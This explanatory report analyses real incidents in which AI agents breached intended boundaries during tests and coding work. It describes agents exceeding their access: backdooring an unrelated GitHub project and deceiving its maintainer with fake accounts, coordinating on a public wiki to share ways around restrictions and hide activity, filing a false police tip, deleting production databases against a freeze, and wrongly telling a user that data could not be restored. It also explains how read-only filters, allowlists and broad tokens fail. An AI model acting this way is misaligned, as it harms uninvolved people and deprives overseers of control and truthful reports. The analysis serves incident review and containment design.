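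These answers are weak evidence of a considered belief. Opus 4.7 also usually claimed authorisation when first asked, but it withdrew the claim every time Anthropic asked who had authorised it. Anthropic does not report asking the Opus 4.6 checkpoint that second question.

Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to abort as soon as it found its target unreachable and kept trying to abort later. It adds that many of the behaviours involved have changed considerably in newer models. The attempts to abort are persuasive evidence that this model did not insist on finishing the task, but weaker evidence that it took care with other people's systems. It first tried to abort because the task was impossible, and when it could not, it read a stranger's personal information without asking whether it was allowed to.

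The judgement is also provisional. Anthropic gave this case only a limited assessment and did not rerun the model from points in the transcript, as it had for the other three incidents. METR is investigating all four, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that its access extends to employees, who may share confidential information. METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research on 5 November, but that work is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

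### A practice target that failed to start in 2024

More than a year earlier, in September 2024, OpenAI (2024) described a broken exercise that had led a model somewhere unexpected. The case appears in the system card for o1, a report on the safety tests OpenAI ran on that family of models. A version of o1-preview without its final safety training was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, but a bug in the test infrastructure had kept the practice target from starting.

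The model searched the network for the missing target and found a management interface for controlling the test machines, which a misconfiguration had left exposed. It briefly tried to repair the target. When that failed, it used the interface to obtain the flag without solving the challenge.

OpenAI had chosen its challenges partly because each had "a working task environment". That evidently did not guarantee that the environment would work at the start of every run, and the models had up to 12 attempts at each challenge.

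In both cases, the target wasn't working and there was an opening that nobody had noticed. The infrastructure broke the task in 2024, but in 2026 the model broke it. The o1 model could also still succeed, because the interface led to the flag, and OpenAI mentions no attempt to give up. Its runs lasted at most 60 rounds of tool use, while the Opus 4.6 checkpoint took more than 1,500 actions.

The two cases also differed in what lay beyond the opening. OpenAI says its security did not depend on the boundary between the practice machines and their host, and the infrastructure remained secure. It called the model's behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expected. It also saw elements of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. The model had gained extra access because it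 could not otherwise achieve its assigned goal. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint did much the same in January 2026, but there was no second boundary between it and other people's computers.

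## Internet access granted on purpose but without limits

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents under test at AISI reached outsiders through a connection that the institute had opened deliberately, whereas the models in Irregular's exercises used one that nobody knew about. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's software.

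This case is accidental only in a loose sense, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It wanted them to download tools, but the connection let them do anything an ordinary user could do, including opening accounts and writing to strangers. Several mistakes made the agents more likely to misuse the access they didn't need.

### Two practice networks and an open connection

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with one it already used. According to OpenAI, the agents had to compromise three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope.

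Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's infrastructure, and this separation held. AISI says that no agent tried to break out or attack the institute's systems. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in six runs Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. Both statements can be true if the password would only have given the model more rights on a machine it was already using.

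The virtual machines protected AISI, but no comparable barrier protected anyone else from the agents. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it had told to hack had the widest access.

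Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing. Given that and the disabled classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI replies that such settings were common practice in testing advanced models. That is a partial defence at best, because the developers who dropped their safeguards for Irregular's exercises believed the network was closed.

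| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures don't measure how dangerous each model is. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Counting runs instead of actions gives 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is fairer but still weak, because some runs influenced each other.

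### An attack on an unrelated software project

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched there for related projects. According to The Hacker News, two coincidences led to the agent's mistake. One project's name matched a keyword from the exercise's theme, and a second developer's email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither developer had any connection to the test.

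An agent that can search the whole internet for clues will almost certainly find a few false ones. Irregular's check for name collisions would not have prevented this, because almost any theme a designer chooses will have keywords that appear somewhere on GitHub.

The agent planned to get malicious code into a program that one of the developers maintained, then wait for an automatic update to carry it into the practice network. It submitted the code with a real bug fix as a proposed change and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied this, rewrote its earlier submission and vouched for itself from a second account. The effort lasted about 34 hours. AISI had never seen an agent direct this kind of deception at real people without prompting.

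The maintainer rejected the change. GitHub had also held back the automated checks on it, as the site does for first-time contributors. A person found the agent's code elsewhere, ran it in an isolated container because it looked suspicious, and later gave the public warning. Running the code gave the agent brief control inside the container, where it set up a program to collect GitHub credentials but never retrieved any.

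None of these safeguards belonged to AISI. The institute has found no real-world harm as a result, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent continued until it reached its token limit.

### Separate runs that shared an account

AISI was assessing each agent separately, but the open internet let them find one another. In a different run, a Mythos 5 agent was using GitHub to direct its attack and deliberately published an access token for its account. Agents in three other runs found the token and used it. The first agent left instructions for sharing the account, which GitHub later suspended.

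The same agent had put a malicious installer into 145 repositories, the folders where GitHub stores projects. Its code ran in at least 53 containers belonging to GitHub's automated update service. AISI found no evidence that the code got out of those containers.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that picked up the token. OpenAI says the model used it to check whether a machine in the range was fetching updates, and also tried to get around limits on accounts and requests. In its other unsanctioned action, the model used its permission to connect to the internet to make a server inside its test environment reachable from outside. The server held attack code for software on the range, but the setup failed, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

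The sharing also made the test a worse measure of individual ability, because an agent that takes over another's account and files is no longer making an independent attempt.

### Deliberate choices and mistakes

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. They include the disabled classifiers and the internet access, both of which AISI chose. The errors in its prompts were unintentional, and AISI had let other weaknesses persist without deciding that they were acceptable for the newest models.

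The plainest error was that some task prompts declared off-limits the network an agent needed for the intended solution. AISI says this led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not finish without going out of scope. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of them. Those 10 runs are a different set from the 10 in which agents acted against outsiders.

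Because of the error, the prompt prohibited the route that the designers had planned, so only an agent that disobeyed it could solve the task inside the range. As in the January run at Irregular, the internet was open while a fault made the task impossible as the agent understood it. This time, correcting the prompt would have made the task solvable again.

The prompts also contained no rules for using the internet. AISI intended the agents' authority to end at the edge of the practice network, but the agents had to go outside it to download tools. They had a list of targets they could attack, but it didn't cover what else they could do outside the network. Even so, the omission is a poor excuse for deceiving a stranger. A human tester with the same list would surely have understood that an unlisted developer was not a target.

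AISI says it had not previously seen a need to forbid such behaviour in models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. The institute was therefore relying on that training to limit how the models used an otherwise open connection.

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, less capable models, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The Hacker News reports that AISI had delayed work on restricting agents to approved domains since April because it gave priority to building harder ranges. Harder ranges probably added to the danger by giving agents more reason to look outside them.

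This latent fault was unusual because it could develop without anyone changing a setting. An engineer who compared the network with its specification would have found that they matched. To notice the problem, someone had to ask whether the specification was still safe for the newest model.

The delayed domain restrictions might not have stopped the main attack either. Programmers get many of their tools from GitHub, so an allowlist for this test could easily have included it. Agents could then still have opened accounts and proposed malicious changes there, unless AISI also restricted what they could do on the site. The allowlist would more reliably have blocked the file-transfer service that the agent used to send files to the maintainers.

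### Agents that strayed from a solvable task

AISI reports that in some runs, an agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The faulty prompts may have made such behaviour more likely, but they were not necessary for it.

AISI's finding doesn't rule out difficulty as a cause, because a task can be solvable in principle and still be too hard for the agent. An agent that has tried every approach it can think of may be in much the same position whether the solution is missing or well hidden. Access to the open internet, which AISI had provided on purpose, also remains a possible cause.

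Open access made the attacks possible but does not fully explain them. The vast majority of the 122 runs went as intended, and AISI identified no unsanctioned actions by five of the seven models. Whether an agent used the connection to attack also depended on something about the particular model, task or run.

A mistaken belief that the internet was simulated is also harder to excuse here than in Irregular's exercises, where the prompts stated that there was no internet connection. Mythos 5's reasoning contained evidence both for and against such a belief. At one stage it ruled out an attack on PyPI because it could cause real-world harm. Shortly before submitting the malicious change, it concluded that GitHub was probably real.

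AISI's first analysis relied on summaries of the model's reasoning, which may not accurately reflect what the model was considering. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had access to the full reasoning and ran simulated replays. They inferred that the model had probably favoured whatever conclusion let it continue.

### An alarm about unusual traffic

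On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change.

AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. It says it ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day, according to Out-Law, the institute disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency.

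The response was fast, but the alert came late, since the unsanctioned behaviour dated back as far as 25 July. The monitoring that caught it was general protection for AISI's systems, and it reacted to the unusual route the data took. If the agent had used an ordinary connection to GitHub from the start, its traffic might have looked like that of an agent downloading a tool.

Because AISI allowed internet access, it could not simply treat any outside connection as a fault, as Irregular could. A monitor for this test would have had to judge what an agent was doing with each connection, which AISI concedes is difficult in security tests.

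Some signs should have been easier to judge, though. An agent has no obvious need to email a software developer or invent a reviewer to attack a simulated network. A person or a second model reading the transcript could have questioned those actions without understanding the details of the attack. The main run lasted long enough that even an occasional review could have caught the problem.

AISI still found its problem in days, while the faults in Irregular's exercises went unnoticed for months. It informed OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The institute also scanned roughly 40,000 samples from past tests for earlier cases, The Hacker News reports.

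AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls. On 1 October 2026, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluations.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the attack on the software project about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier publication of a malicious package on PyPI. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues later wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for that purpose. By early December 2026, METR had not published a review.

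## Web tools that could change what they were meant only to read

AISI's agents needed a small part of the internet, so AISI gave them access to all of it. A common compromise is to let agents read the web but not change it. OpenAI set that limit for agents doing web research in the spring of 2026, but the agents still left thousands of messages on a public website. Anthropic also let some of its test agents work with web forms, and some of those forms reached real authorities, including a police department with an unsolved murder case.

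In these cases, the agents had permission to use the web, their web tools worked, and nobody had left a network open by mistake. The people who set the limits had underestimated how hard it is to separate reading a page from changing something.

### Requests that read and requests that write

A browser, or an agent's web tool, communicates with a site by sending it requests. Each request has an address and a method, a word that indicates the kind of request. The two most common methods are GET and POST. GET retrieves a copy of whatever is at the address, such as an article or a picture. POST sends data for the site to process, such as an order, a comment or a password.

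The technical standard for web requests classes GET as "safe", meaning that the sender of a GET request is not asking the site to change anything. Search engines depend on this convention to keep their crawlers from doing harm as they follow enormous numbers of links.

An obvious way to give an agent read-only access is to let GET requests through and block the rest. This filter is easy to build and works on most sites. But GET is only a label that the sender puts on a request, and the program that runs the site decides what to do with it. A GET address can carry data, such as the words typed into a search page, and a careless programmer can just as easily write a site that saves that data. The filter lets such a request through even though it changes what the site stores.

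Programmers have known about this fault for a long time. In 2005, Google released a browser add-on called Web Accelerator, which loaded the links on a page before anyone clicked them. Some web applications used ordinary links as delete buttons, so the add-on triggered deletions and people lost data. These applications had broken the convention that following a link should not change data, but this had done little visible harm until a tool relied on that convention.

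A read-only rule is harder to check than a closed network. The owner of a sandbox can test whether it has a route to the internet, but GET requests are harmless only if the software behind every site the agent can reach treats them as read-only, and the owner controls almost none of that software.

Even a well-written site usually records something when somebody reads it, because web servers log the addresses that visitors request, whether or not the pages exist. This matters little while the log is private, but if outsiders can read it, an agent could leave them a message by requesting an address that contains the text, much as Lampson's service could hide data in the customer's bill.

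### A message board on a dormant wiki

DSE Wiki is a German-language programming site that visitors can edit. It is about 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages on it.

The public learned of this on 4 September 2026, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found the posts on the wiki and worked out from them what had probably happened. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says the agents' assignment was some sort of web research benchmark, a standard test of how well a model finds information online. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the internet but not to write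 on it.

The agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak, which cites the researchers' findings. Activity rose sharply in June, when the agents started to address one another. They asked for answers to the test, pooled their results and shared techniques for getting around their restrictions. Some posts discussed how to hide the activity, attack the wiki or pose as its moderators.

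Counts of the messages differ because sources counted different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. ICT Business reports about 18,000 posts, and nearly 17,000 edits that the researchers identified as the work of agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the episode lasted six weeks and that the posts carried 3,700 different names that the agents had given themselves. The number of names doesn't reliably indicate the number of agents, since one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same one. The site had averaged two edits a year before the episode, and during it received more than 400 posts a day.

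About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Azure has many other customers, so this alone would be weak evidence that OpenAI ran the agents. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on the German wiki, which confirms that it ran the agents on that site.

### Why the read-only limit did not hold

Most parts of this arrangement worked as intended. The web tool fetched pages for agents doing research. The wiki accepted contributions from strangers, as wikis are designed to. OpenAI's limit presumably also stopped the agents from posting on many ordinary sites, since they resorted to an obscure German one.

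The limit failed because the agents could use their read access to make changes on this particular site. If the wiki accepted edits through GET requests, a filter that judged requests by their method would have allowed them. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know every technical detail of what the agents did.

That uncertainty affects what to call the case. If the tool allowed every GET request and the wiki treated some of them as edits, the boundary worked as configured but allowed too much. If the agents tricked the tool into sending something it should have blocked, the case was an escape. Something kept the agents from succeeding for 13 days after their first attempt, but it could have been OpenAI's tool, the wikis' own settings or the agents' unfamiliarity with the software. The available evidence fits the first explanation better, because the agents wrote to the wikis using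 access that OpenAI had given them for reading.

In either case, nobody intended the opening, but the agents used it on purpose. They knew enough about their restrictions to trade advice on getting around them, so it is hard to call their part an innocent mistake.

The wiki's lack of visitors probably made things worse. An open wiki relies on regular readers to notice and undo bad edits. On a busy site, hundreds of strange messages a day would have drawn complaints quickly. DSE Wiki still accepted edits from anyone but had lost most of the people who might have checked them. This weakness had caused almost no trouble for ten years.

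Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. OpenAI could neither confine an old public wiki nor vouch for its software, so the agents' confinement was incomplete. The same was true of millions of other sites the agents could reach through the tool.

The wiki also linked runs that should have been separate. AISI's agents had shared a GitHub account after one of them published its access token, but that involved only four runs. On the wiki, agents could collect other agents' answers on a large scale, and a score obtained that way is a poor measure of how well a model does research. This would have damaged the test just as much if the agents had written nothing offensive and the wiki's owner had never minded.

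Agents could also make this kind of contact without the public internet. A week before the wiki report, METR's researchers had described more than 1,200 OpenAI agents posting to a makeshift message board built out of an internal sandboxing tool. That tool also had a legitimate purpose but could store text that other agents could read. Blocking web access would have protected the German wiki but would not have stopped these agents from communicating.

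### Other websites and OpenAI's response

The discovery set off a search for similar sites. On 9 September, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported at least 12 more on which agents had apparently taken unauthorised actions. The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. The group's name includes a word that the agents used in only three of their posts on DSE Wiki.

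These totals overlap and deserve more caution than the figures for the German wiki. Most finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed much of the material. Volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell which company ran them. Von Arx and her colleagues still added ten previously undisclosed sites to their report.

If even some of these finds are genuine, blocking the agents from one defective wiki would not have been enough. Text that a visitor sends can stay up for others to read on both a chemistry class's wiki and a German programming site, though the two have little else in common.

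OpenAI knew about the wiki before the researchers published. Activity there fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened. Nolan (2026) criticised the company in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* for then staying quiet for weeks. According to Axios, by 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and had promised, in the following weeks, a framework for disclosing similar events.

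Because of the delay, the owners of other sites had no reason to check for such messages until outsiders told them what to look for. OpenAI was also in the best position to identify the remaining sites, because its records of the agents' requests should show which sites the agents had visited. The volunteers had to search the web for traces and guess who had left them.

### A practice form and the real one

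Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its own transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, and later expanded to tests that deliberately gave Claude internet access to measure its performance on real-world tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the cases found in the wider review. Three of them involved forms on real websites. In most of the others, Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete its task as given.

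In one test, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form to work with. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model then found the real website and submitted the form there.

The test had no safeguard to keep the model from moving from the practice copy to the live website. A good practice form closely resembles the real one, so a model that can complete the first can also complete the second. Once the copy was gone, the nearest substitute was the real form, and submitting it had real consequences. The live website worked normally when it accepted a form from a visitor, as did the browser, since the test gave the model access to the internet. The practice copy may also have been working in the runs where the model closed it.

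In the January security exercise, the model lost its target and searched more widely. Here the search was much shorter, because a search for a government form by name is likely to find the official version. A person who closed the wrong browser tab might do the same, but would probably notice that the page was now on a government website and know not to press the button. The model also had the page's address, so the missing barrier does not fully excuse it.

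A narrow allowlist would have contained this failure. A form-filling test needs the practice copy and perhaps a few reference pages, but not the government's own submission page. Without access to that page, the model would have reported an error or wasted some time.

The US State Department separately disclosed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through the department's live website. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) discusses this disclosure alongside the practice-form case, but notes that Anthropic's report does not name the agency that received the form. The two accounts may describe the same events, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

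Reports disagree about when the visa applications were submitted. PJ Media cites a State Department official as saying that 19 arrived in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places all 20 in 2026, with one in May and 19 in August, and adds that they were incomplete. The difference matters for judging Anthropic's monitoring, because the 19 applications to a government department went unreported for about 14 months if they were submitted in August 2025, and for about two if they were submitted in August 2026.

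### A confirmation page that never came

In another evaluation, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, to stop before submitting a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page first. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the forms went to an undisclosed government website.

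The instruction was reasonable, and by this account the model was trying to follow it. Many websites show a summary of the user's answers and ask the user to confirm them. This one evidently didn't, at least not where the model expected. Websites don't have to include this step, so the site was working properly too.

The instruction to "stop before the final submission" was clear only to someone who knew which click on the website was final. A button marked "Continue" may open another page or submit the form, and a first-time visitor may have to press it to find out which. People make this mistake too, but an agent that repeats a task many times can make a series of real submissions because of one wrong assumption.

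A filter that blocked POST requests would have prevented the unwanted submissions, but it could also have stopped the model on the first page and made the test useless. Forms with several pages often use POST both to pass answers from one page to the next and to submit the whole form. While the problem in the wiki case was that a request to read could make a change, here a filter might not be able to distinguish the harmless steps from the irreversible one.

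Testers could have avoided the ambiguity by sending the model to a copy of the site that discards whatever it receives. They could also have tried the form themselves and told the model exactly which button not to press. Either measure takes work for each website, which is impractical when an automated process chooses the sites.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had such a process running on 18 July 2026. It gave Haiku 4.5 randomly selected web pages and had the model invent and carry out example tasks on them. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip through the form at 11:27 that night.

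The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's message to the police: "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe a suspect. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the optional name and contact fields blank, so they could not have replied.

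Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from buying things, opening accounts or logging in to them, giving out personal data, and submitting "anything destructive". They did not rule out submitting forms. Most of these prohibitions cover recognisable actions, whereas "anything destructive" required the model to judge the effects of what it sent. A false tip can waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, even though it deletes no data and breaks no website. The model should have recognised that it should not send invented text to a murder inquiry.

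The other rules may have made the result look more like a genuine tip. One barred the agent from entering personal data, a sensible precaution on unfamiliar websites. The police form let people leave out their names, which can encourage nervous witnesses to come forward. The agent could therefore submit a made-up statement anonymously.

Each part of the process worked as intended. The process picked a random page, the model produced an example task, and the form accepted a tip. The design failed because it assumed that practising on a random page would be harmless. A process that visits enough of the web will eventually reach tip lines, complaint forms and appeals for help.

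Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says further analysis could change this view. The tip gives this interpretation some support, because a competent attempt at deception would be unlikely to refer to a description that did not exist or ask for a reply without giving an address. Whatever Claude intended, the police received a statement from a supposed witness to events around a killing.

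The police site marked the submission as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets tips. Officials did not explain why. The filter may have reacted to the message or the way the model sent it, but there is no basis for assuming it would catch the next submission.

Anthropic's explanation for most of its findings does not fit this case or the missing confirmation page well. The company calls the pattern "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. PJ Media likewise concludes that a program may treat a restriction as something to overcome. That describes the practice form fairly well, at least when the copy failed to load. In Philadelphia, however, nothing blocked the model, and no instruction prohibited the form. Training a model to give up more readily would probably not have stopped it, because the task appeared to be going well.

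### The delay and the dispute over severity

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the automated process responsible. It notified the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the department announced the incident shortly before Anthropic published its report, in the interests of transparency.

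Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The company first searched for incidents as serious as the break-ins it disclosed over the summer, and turned to milder cases only after finding no more of those. That order makes sense given the huge number of old transcripts, but it doesn't explain why nothing flagged the submission in July. The test required the model to visit outside websites, so an alert for every connection to one would not have helped, but a program could have listed every form the model sent. Someone with no technical knowledge could have skimmed that list and seen that a police tip line did not belong on it.

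The nine days that followed are harder to defend on technical grounds. By then Anthropic knew which site had received the tip and when, so it could have sent the police a short notice at once and the full analysis later.

The White House also objected. Anthropic briefed the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, on the cases involving government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the unit called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The unit told AI companies that they must notify affected parties and repair any harm, but PJ Media notes that it specified no penalty for companies that don't.

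The word "fraudulent" is easier to understand from the agencies' side, because they had received forms that did not come from real applicants or witnesses. It is still a strong word for a model that pressed the wrong button while trying to stop.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September. The comparison is fair for the three forms. Opus 4.7 had taken data from a company's live database and continued after recognising that the site was real, whereas the Philadelphia police found no unauthorised access to their systems and no compromised data. But the department argued that its safeguards had limited the effect of the tip without making the act less serious.

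The police have the better argument about how much credit Anthropic deserves for the outcome, because their own spam filter stopped the tip. Anthropic warned that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more powerful, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. For a web form, though, the harm may depend less on the model's power than on who receives the form. Haiku 4.5 was far from Anthropic's strongest model, and a more convincing tip sent through the same form might have led a detective to look for a suspect who did not exist.

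## Coding agents that reached live business systems

Most people who use AI agents want to write or repair software, not test the agents. The most important boundary in this work is between the live version of a system and a practice version. Programmers call the live version production, and it serves real customers and stores their data. They try out changes in a development or staging environment, a separate copy where a mistake should do no harm. Both versions often run on the same cloud service, so an agent can get from one to the other without breaking any network rule.

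### One database for practice and live data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. He was using Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

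At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, so the agent could delete real records whenever it worked on the app. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two databases. When some of the agent's database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands without waiting for approval.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Software companies usually enforce a freeze with technical locks. SaaStr says Replit had no way to do this, so the order existed only as text in the conversation.

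The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model's later explanation is newly written text, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the database could be restored.

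The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback function that also reversed database changes. Reading the guide would have shortened the crisis, but the agent would still have deleted the database. The guide described the function as affecting "your entire development environment", so a user who believed that the live database was separate could reasonably have doubted that a rollback would restore it.

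SaaStr accepts some blame for not checking how many databases it had. Lemkin also kept working with an agent that had already ignored the freeze. But the shared database was Replit's design, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database and gives the published app a separate one. This separation would have protected the live records even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

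### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database for several days, even though it had a separate staging environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how this happened. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

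On 24 April, the agent was doing a routine job in staging when it found that a credential did not match. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token to authorise the request and found one in a file unrelated to its job. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

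PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane writes that Railway never warned him of this, and that he would not have kept the token in a file if he had known.

There was no confirmation step either. The agent sent its command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and the API carried out deletions immediately. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the agent like any automated script with a valid token.

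The volume also held PocketOS's routine backups, so these disappeared with the database. The latest copy the company could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

After Crane published his account, Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so the backups were little help in the meantime to a firm with customers waiting.

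Crane blames both suppliers. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, and its agent had instructions not to run irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. Abdelwahab says the agent deleted the data because it misread its task, and that it bypassed protections Railway had built. He concedes that Railway's setup process made it too easy to create an overly powerful token. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

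Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab lists types that cover only one workspace, or one project and environment. None of the ordinary tokens he lists is limited to one kind of operation. If PocketOS needed to manage the addresses of its live services, even a token for one project and environment might have allowed the agent to delete the live project's storage. A staging-only token would have prevented that, but PocketOS could not have used it to manage the live addresses.

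PocketOS could have limited the damage by keeping a recent copy of its data with another company. It is harder to blame Crane for the token, because neither the token's name nor its purpose indicated how much it could do. The agent also erred by deleting storage without checking what was in it, regardless of what the token allowed. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that safety rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls.

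### How one key can cancel a sandbox

Even a sound sandbox might not have saved PocketOS's database, because Railway's computers destroyed it and the agent only had to send them a short message.

Even a sandbox with no technical flaws would not have stopped the agent from deleting the database. Its access rules would have let the agent read the project's files, one of which contained the token. Its allowlist would have included Railway, because the job involved systems hosted there. The agent would have sent the request with the token, and Railway would have found the token valid and deleted the volume that held the database.

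The agent can therefore do anything that any key within its reach permits on any service it can contact. An engineer who inspects only the sandbox's settings will underestimate the agent's access. A key's intended use doesn't limit what it can do. Crane knew that the token was for web addresses, but Railway's API checked only which account it belonged to.

Such a key may sit in a file for years without causing harm because its owner uses it only for the same small job. An agent that meets an obstacle is far more likely than the owner to find a new use for it. Models in the security exercises also used passwords from files to get further into real systems, but they were supposed to be looking for credentials, while the PocketOS agent was doing maintenance.

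Keeping all credentials away from the agent would remove this route, but an agent that never finds a key can still have too much power if the company lets it act with an employee's permissions.

### An outage in Amazon's cloud

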